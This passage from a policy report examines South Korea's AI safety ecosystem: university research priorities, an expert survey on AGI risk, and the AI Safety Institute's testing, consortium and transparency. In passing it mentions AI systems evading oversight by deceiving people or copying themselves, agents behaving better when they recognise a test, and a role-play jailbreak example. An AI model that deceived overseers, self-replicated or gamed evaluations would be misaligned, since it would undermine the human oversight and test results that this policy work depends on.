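| Harmful content, red teaming or guard models | 3 |
| Fairness | 3 |
| Robustness, or staying reliable when conditions change | 2 |
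| AI risk in general | 1 |
| Other machine learning | 11 |

None of the 20 titles mentions loss of control, human oversight, deception by AI systems, dangerous capabilities, weapons or cyberattacks. More than half do not mention any safety subject, including the titles of papers on forecasting and on transferring hairstyles between photographs.

The count is only a guide, because a paper may include a relevant experiment that its title doesn't mention, and the other 44 publications may differ. The list omits most of KAIST's work but includes both of the KAIST-led papers on guard models and red teaming, so it doesn't separate the two universities neatly either. The centre's own categories are no better for counting, since it files the hairstyle paper under fairness and safety, and *Fair Clustering via Alignment* under transparency and explainability.

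In 2026 the Center for Trustworthy AI held seminars on AI agents and on the development of safety research around the world, and Eun-Ju Lee took part in a consultation on a plan for South Korea's "AI safety ecosystem", according to the centre's *Conferences*. Other events dealt with courts, privacy and the reliability of AI. The interest in agents may lead to research on controlling them, though seminars require far fewer resources than experiments.

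KAIST has also studied the politics of advanced AI. Kyung Ryul Park's team worked with Mila, the University of Oxford and other European universities on a report about multinational AI development. KAIST's *A Blueprint for Multinational Development* (2025) describes the report as a study of whether countries need a joint body to develop advanced AI and whether one is feasible. Such a body could affect who runs powerful AI systems, but the report does not test whether those systems can be controlled.

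### Korean experts worry about control too

Korean experts see loss of control as a danger, even though there is little research on it. In December 2024, ETRI, the institute that houses the AISI, published a survey of 96 Korean experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual work that people can. In 정 (2024), *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교*, each expert could choose up to three reasons why AGI might be dangerous. Loss of control received 20.7% of the choices, more than any other reason. Disinformation received 13.5% and bias 6.0%.

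About 48% of the experts expected AGI to bring more benefits than risks, 28% expected more risks than benefits, and 24% thought the two were equal. When asked to choose the greatest threat to humanity's survival, 49 of the 96 chose climate change, 26 chose nuclear war and 10 chose AGI.

정 also compared their opinions on 50 safety practices with those of foreign experts. Scores run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

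| What an AGI developer should do | Korean experts | Foreign experts |
|---|---|---|
| Test its models for dangerous capabilities | 1.66 | 1.88 |
| Assess risks before release | 1.64 | 1.90 |
| Stop developing a model that shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 0.98 | 1.61 |
| Commission an outside audit of a powerful model before release | 0.91 | 1.80 |
| Have a substantial share of staff work on safety | 0.33 | 1.69 |
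| Increase the scale of training only gradually | −0.17 | 1.16 |
| Avoid releasing a model far more capable than existing ones | −0.69 | 0.64 |

Korean experts rated 42 of the 50 practices lower than foreign experts did. They supported testing almost as strongly, but were much less willing to slow development or move staff away from it. The largest gap in the survey, 1.36 points, was on how many staff should work on safety. These results fit the promote-first approach that Park, Cho and Lim described, but do not prove that government policy caused the differences.

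Opinions also differed within South Korea. Technology developers, including those at universities, are the best equipped to build tests for dangerous AI, but they supported the safety practices less than legal and policy researchers did, with an average of 0.83 compared with 1.23. Among the foreign experts, staff at leading AI companies were the most supportive, with an average of 1.54, compared with 1.16 for academics.

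The comparison has a serious weakness because many of the foreign experts worked at companies trying to build AGI or at institutes that study catastrophic risks, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People who take such jobs probably already believe the danger is real. A survey of ordinary computer scientists in Britain or the United States might produce results much closer to the Korean survey's.

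The high score for loss of control is also partly due to the question, because people asked about a future system as capable as humans will naturally think about control. If asked about a bank's loan model, they would think about bias. The survey results support some research on both control and bias.

### Should the universities change their priorities?

Supporters of trustworthiness research have a good case, because banks and employers already use algorithms to make decisions about people, and tests for superintelligence don't help the applicants they reject. The Center for Trustworthy AI says in *Who We Are* that it wants its standards to address "specific social risks and harms" and to give developers measures they can use. Researchers can also find out fairly quickly whether these measures work, for example by comparing approval rates before and after changing a loan model. They have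 no comparable data on AI disempowering humanity.

Some of the work on everyday harms also helps against severe ones. A better guard model can block both insults and questions about pathogens, and more varied red teaming can expose several kinds of dangerous answers. Explainable AI might one day help people notice that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, has a chapter on building trustworthy, secure and reliable systems.

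Kim Myung-ju, the AISI's director, said in October 2025 that safety institutes around the world were shifting their attention from theoretical threats to more immediate security risks, such as malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). Guard models and red teaming fit this shift well.

But the same research agenda from Singapore lists assessing loss-of-control risk separately from evaluating systems and measuring their effects on society. That separation makes sense because a loan model can treat every group equally and still be part of an agent that ignores instructions.

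Waiting for better evidence is also riskier when the potential harm is severe. If a hiring model discriminates, researchers can study its decisions and improve the next version, though the people it rejected have already suffered. An epidemic that someone started with an AI system's help would do enormous harm before anyone could learn from it.

South Korea would still need people who can run the tests on Korean systems and understand the results, even if its universities left this work to foreign researchers, who have more money and access to stronger models. Naver and Kakao are building agents for Korean shops and payment services, and researchers abroad are unlikely to test what happens when a customer cancels an order in Korean halfway through a purchase.

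There is little reason to stop the fairness work, but there is a strong reason to add experiments on control. A laboratory could send an agent on errands in a simulated shop and tell it to stop at a random point in each. If the agent stopped properly in all 300 independent trials, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate under those conditions was below about 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing them all. An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test could still pass, so the researchers would also have to vary how realistic the shop looked and check whether the agent's behaviour changed.

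## How do firms, universities and the AI Safety Institute work together?

Firms, universities and the AISI belong to the same consortium, develop tests together and advise the government. The AISI also tests companies' models, including for severe risks that universities mostly do not work on. But it cannot test an unreleased model unless the company agrees, and according to the science ministry it had not tested any by August 2026. It has published very little about its results.

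### An institute that supports companies

The AISI opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. Its director, Kim Myung-ju, is a professor of information security who contributed to the AI Basic Act, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership*. At the opening he called the institute "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", as Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported. He wanted it to help Korean firms reduce risks that could hurt their business abroad. He had already asked European officials how firms that followed Korean AI law might gain exemptions in Europe, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*.

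This stance should help the AISI learn more, because a company is more likely to show a flawed model to an adviser than to an inspector who can fine it. But finding faults can conflict with promoting exports. If the AISI discovered that a Korean chatbot gave good instructions for growing a pathogen, announcing it would protect the public but hurt the company's foreign sales.

The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. Its British counterpart already had about 130. Around 30 AISI researchers attended a workshop in January 2026, so the institute had probably reached its planned size by then. In October 2025 the director told Yoo that the institute would use sharply increased funding in 2026 to expand its testing and work more closely with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data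 and tests models.

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act a month after the AISI opened. The Act directs the science minister to establish, designate or operate a safety institute that studies AI risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. That makes the AISI harder to abolish than an ordinary ministry project, but does not give it a way to inspect unreleased models.

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need attention at the national level. One is a model that could help someone make or acquire chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Governments singled out these same dangers at the Seoul summit.

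### What has the consortium produced?

On the AISI's opening day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum to form the AI Safety Consortium. Members include Naver, Kakao, KT, Seoul National University, KAIST and Korea University. They agreed to develop and try out safety frameworks, cooperate on technology and study policy, including how South Korea should respond to international rules, according to Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*.

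The AISI wants consortium members to work in small groups on specific projects, and it plans to take the consortium's findings to an international network of safety institutes. A diagram in Korea AISI's *Collaboration* shows the consortium giving the government information and advice, and the government guiding policy. Firms therefore advise the officials who regulate them. Officials need advice from people who understand the systems, but a company can present a complaint about costs as a technical problem. Publishing the advice would let other experts challenge it.

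The consortium's clearest product so far is a set of Korean examples for the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks. AISI staff translated the 2025 edition and added cases from consortium members about Korean law and technology, as Korea AISI explained in *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026). For the 2026 edition, the institute was preparing 26 cases from Korean industry, universities and public bodies, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). These cover subjects such as technical safeguards and misuse.

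Korean readers will find this useful, but it is a modest result for a group that set out to develop safety frameworks. Members may have done more in projects they have not made public.

In January 2025 the director described a more ambitious plan involving some of the same firms. He said the AISI would start building a risk management system that year with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao, to find hidden dangers in AI, analyse them and decide how to reduce them. He argued in Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director* that even the companies did not fully understand these dangers.

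A shared tool could have given the firms a common scale. For example, if the AISI had defined "high" risk for biological misuse, Naver and Kakao could both have used that definition when deciding whether to release a model. Eighteen months later, Naver published ASF 2.0 with its own grid and ratings.

The AISI has also worked on an AI Risk Map, which sorts risks by their causes, the stages at which they arise and the people or systems involved. From July 2025 it discussed the map with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. That November, a Korean delegation to Washington proposed extending the work to national security risks. IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) describes the map as a basis for prevention and oversight standards. Such a map can help a company notice risks it has overlooked, but the company still needs a way to judge when a risk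 is too high.

### Public red teaming and the firms' progress reports

Firms and state bodies were already cooperating before the AISI opened. In April 2024, members of the public tried to make language models misbehave at a red-teaming challenge. The TTA, the standards and testing body, analysed their attempts and identified seven main risks:

- misinformation
- bias and discrimination
- illegal content and information
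- jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards
- cyberattacks
- violations of individual rights
- inconsistent answers

The list mixes harms with ways of causing them. If someone told a chatbot to play a chemist and it explained how to make a nerve agent, the jailbreak would be the method and the illegal information would be the harm. Developers need to know both, because blocking that role would leave the dangerous knowledge in the model.

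A large crowd is good at finding new tricks because a thousand people will try things that a small team would not think of. It is much less useful for measuring severe risks, because most participants could not tell whether instructions for making a pathogen would work, and letting them test the instructions would be irresponsible.

The TTA presented the seven risks at a science ministry conference on 26 November 2024. At the same event, all six Korean firms that had first signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge reported on their progress, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*. They described their risk management plans, their research and how they assigned responsibility for safety.

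Their reports concerned the Pledge rather than the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, even though Samsung had less than three months left to publish the framework it had promised in the Commitments. Samsung later said that its framework fulfilled the Pledge, perhaps partly because that was the promise the government had asked about in public.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, used his keynote to call for ways to quantify a model's risk and for safety institutes to play a bigger role in developing them. The second Seoul commitment, on thresholds, depends on such measurements. In a progress report, Samsung could have told the audience which severe risks it was considering and how it planned to measure them.

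### Who pays for the research?

Firms also fund university research. Naver Cloud paid for KoSBi and SQuARe, datasets on prejudice and sensitive questions. The universities got access to HyperCLOVA, and Naver got data for filtering its own models.

A company that funds research can influence which questions researchers ask. Naver had good commercial reasons to fund work on prejudice and awkward questions, which are everyday problems for a chatbot business. But company funding doesn't explain why so little research deals with severe risks, since AssurAI, a benchmark the science ministry supported, hardly covers them either.

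Naver's involvement did not stop researchers from publishing results that made the company look bad. On KoBBQ, which Naver's researchers built with KAIST, GPT-4 did much better than Naver's CLOVA X. The more serious concern is that a sponsor may decline to fund some research at all, because readers can't tell which results are missing.

### Working with other countries

Foreign institutes can test models without relying on Korean firms for data or money. Soon after opening, the AISI planned to work with Japan and Singapore to study why models answer the same question differently in different languages. British, Japanese, Singaporean and Korean institutes later jointly assessed models from Google and Mistral AI, according to MLex's *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks*.

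Such a joint test can reveal faults that a single institute would miss. If a model refuses to explain how to steal a car when asked in English but explains it when asked in Korean, the British testers would pass it and the Korean testers would not. Joint testing also makes favouritism harder, because testers in several countries see the results.

The AISI's work with American partners has concentrated on weapons. In January 2026 the institute hosted a four-day exchange on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with 11 Americans from the State Department, two national laboratories and the US government's AI testing centre. AISI researchers described software that automatically writes test questions about these weapons and tests of AI agents in sealed-off environments, according to Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). They also discussed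 uplift, or how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. This work is closer to the Seoul commitments than any of the Korean benchmarks are.

The ten-member network of safety institutes has dropped "safety" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after British-led calls for a change, according to *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025). The new name suits the AISI's technical work well enough, since measuring dangerous abilities is useful under either name.

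### Which models has the AISI tested?

By August 2026 the AISI had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all after release, according to ministry figures in Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). Some tests checked whether the models could carry out cyberattacks. The AISI has evaluated about two models a month with a staff of about 30, some of whom work on policy or basic research. Unless it automates most of its testing, it probably cannot examine every model in depth.

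The first published result came on 29 December 2025, when the ministry announced that Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). The ministry, the AISI and the TTA ran the evaluation together.

Because Kakao did not run this test, it is better evidence than Kakao's own later test of Kanana-2. But Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 were weak comparisons, since Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Mistral 0.3 was even older. Kanana could be safer than both and still be less safe than the models people were choosing between at the end of 2025.

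The AISI's director told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that the institute had also tested models in the government's project to build a national AI model, and had taken part in checks before Kakao and the National Assembly put AI to use. It is unclear whether the project tests included Naver's entry. The checks for Kakao and the assembly could be consistent with the ministry's statement that no evaluation took place before release, because an organisation can check a model before using it even if the developer released it months earlier. The checks may also have taken place after August.

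The timing of a test matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the AISI found a dangerous ability in a chatbot that runs only on Naver's servers, Naver could add a filter the same day. Kakao could not add one to the copies of Kanana-2 that people have already downloaded. It could publish a safer version, but people could keep using the old one.

Other countries test some models before release. Five leading developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, give the US government's testing centre early access. At a White House meeting in August 2026, officials and companies discussed allowing up to 30 days for cyberattack tests before release, but also considered exempting open-weight models, for which early tests are most valuable.

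The British institute tested an OpenAI model before release on a simulated company network with 32 stages. In two of ten attempts, the model completed an attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56% at the 95% confidence level. Estimating it to within about ten percentage points would take around 60 attempts, which helps explain why the AISI's director expects agent tests to need much more computing power and money.

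South Korea has no legal channel for this kind of early test, Money Today reported, and the ministry did not say whether it would create one. The director said companies do not let testers in just because the AISI wants to test, so access to models still has to be worked out through diplomacy and new rules.

He has also asked the government for a testing site that companies could share, cut off from outside networks so that an agent could not damage other systems during a test. The site might also make it easier for evaluators to get access to unreleased models, because companies would not have to put them on evaluators' ordinary computers. It would not change the AISI's role, which the director said does not include approving or stopping releases. If the institute found that an assistant could help someone grow a pathogen, it could explain the danger to the company and the government, which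 would decide what to do.

### Should the AISI publish its results?

In January 2025 the director said the AISI would keep its evaluation results confidential. The Kanana announcement shows that the institute has not applied this policy strictly, but Kanana's was the only published result the ministry cited in August 2026. The AISI publishes other material more freely. In September 2026 it released the fifth issue of its *AI Safety Forecast Report*, an analysis of news coverage that ranked AI safety institutes as the leading topic. The institute warned that the ranking reflected its own interests and choice of news.

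The best argument for confidentiality is that firms take part voluntarily. Suppose the AISI privately tells Naver that one of its models fails a weapons test. Naver can fix the model and bring in the next one for testing. If the AISI announces the failure, Naver may stop cooperating. The public would then know about one bad model, but the AISI would lose the chance to help make later ones safer. Publishing full details could also show criminals which tricks work.

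The director also raised the problem that institutes use different criteria and tools. A model may score 80 in South Korea and 70 in Britain only because the tests differ, and newspapers would probably still compare the scores.

The case for publication is that outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether firms keep their promises. A private report to the AISI could be consistent with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments' provisions on sensitive information, but it would not meet the promises of openness to the public. Naver and Samsung could each disclose that the AISI tested a model, and when, without revealing any dangerous prompts.

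Publishing only some results can mislead readers more than publishing none. Suppose ten companies have their models tested, and each decides afterwards whether to allow publication. If six models beat foreign competitors and only those six companies agree, readers will see six Korean successes and none of the four failures. The only result the ministry cited was a Korean success. Nothing suggests that the ministry hid a worse one, but outsiders cannot tell what the other evaluations found.

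The ministry defended its record by saying that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models and that Britain had published only two, both joint projects with the United States. Money Today's own account of the British report on OpenAI's model makes the defence hard to accept, unless the ministry was using a very narrow definition.

As a fair compromise, the AISI could publish a list of the models it tests, with the date and subjects of each test, whether it came before release and whether the developer fixed any serious problem. It could delay the announcement until the fix was ready and withhold the questions and the successful attacks. Most importantly, the AISI and the company would agree before the test on what to publish, so that neither could change its mind after a bad score.

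The AISI's own goals are another reason to be more open. Its director wants other countries to accept Korean test results, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market. Foreign officials will be reluctant to accept those results if they cannot see how the AISI reached its conclusions.

### How independent are the tests?

A small group of organisations fills most of the roles in Korean safety testing.

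| Organisation | Tests it helped write | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao | AssurAI | Consortium member; the AISI and TTA tested its Kanana model |
| Naver | KoSBi, SQuARe, KoBBQ | Consortium member; pays for university research |
| KAIST | SQuARe, KoBBQ, AssurAI | Consortium member |
| Seoul National University | KoSBi, SQuARe | Consortium member |
| TTA | AssurAI | Analysed the red-teaming challenge; tested Kanana with the ministry and the AISI |

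The same people also appear in several places. Alice Oh of KAIST and Eun-Ju Lee of Seoul National University, who both worked on SQuARe, attended the AISI's opening as heads of university research centres. Lee later took part in a consultation on a plan for the country's "AI safety ecosystem", and the AISI was preparing a master plan on that subject in December 2025. This overlap is not surprising in a small field, where few people know enough about both Korean society and language models to write a good test. Excluding everyone who has worked with a company would leave the government with worse advice.

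A company that helps choose the subjects for a test can contribute useful knowledge, but the risk is greater when it also grades its own model's answers, as Kakao did with Kanana-2. Other bodies ran the official Kanana test, but if their tools included AssurAI, Kakao had still helped write the questions.

The AISI's director sits on Kakao's panel of ethics advisers, although his institute tests the company's models. The official Kanana result came out months before Kakao announced the panel, so there is no reason to think his role influenced that test. But the AISI may have to tell Kakao that a future model is dangerous, and its staff know that their director advises the company. He could leave the panel, or hand all decisions about Kakao to someone else and publish that rule.

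The science ministry also has a conflict of interest. It promotes the AI industry, and the government wants its project to build a national AI model to succeed. A poor safety result from the AISI would embarrass the ministry that set up the institute. Being part of ETRI gives the AISI little protection, because ETRI also depends on government money. A rule letting the institute publish findings without the ministry's approval would protect it much more.

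Some safeguards already exist. Anyone can download most of the Korean benchmarks and repeat a published test. Competition also helps, as when KT's researchers tested Naver's model. Foreign institutes take part in some evaluations. In November 2026 the ministry and the AISI recruited 80 members of the public to report AI errors and dangers. The AISI checks their reports and passes them on to the companies. These volunteers could find problems that no benchmark includes, but only in products that people can already use.

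The AISI's director says it cannot do every evaluation, and he wants specialised companies to take on different fields, since testing for chemical weapons and testing for teenage addiction require different experts. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* reported that one such company, Selectstar, offers custom tests and red teaming for businesses. Selectstar also helped build AssurAI. A tester that depends on its clients for money has a reason not to upset them, so the AISI would need to repeat some of the tests itself.

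The AISI's published list of tasks does not include checking whether a company follows its own framework. Even a fully independent test of HyperCLOVA X would not show whether Naver had carried out the quarterly reviews it planned in 2024. The AISI could check that without any access to the model, by asking Naver for the dates of the reviews, the tests it used and the decisions that followed.
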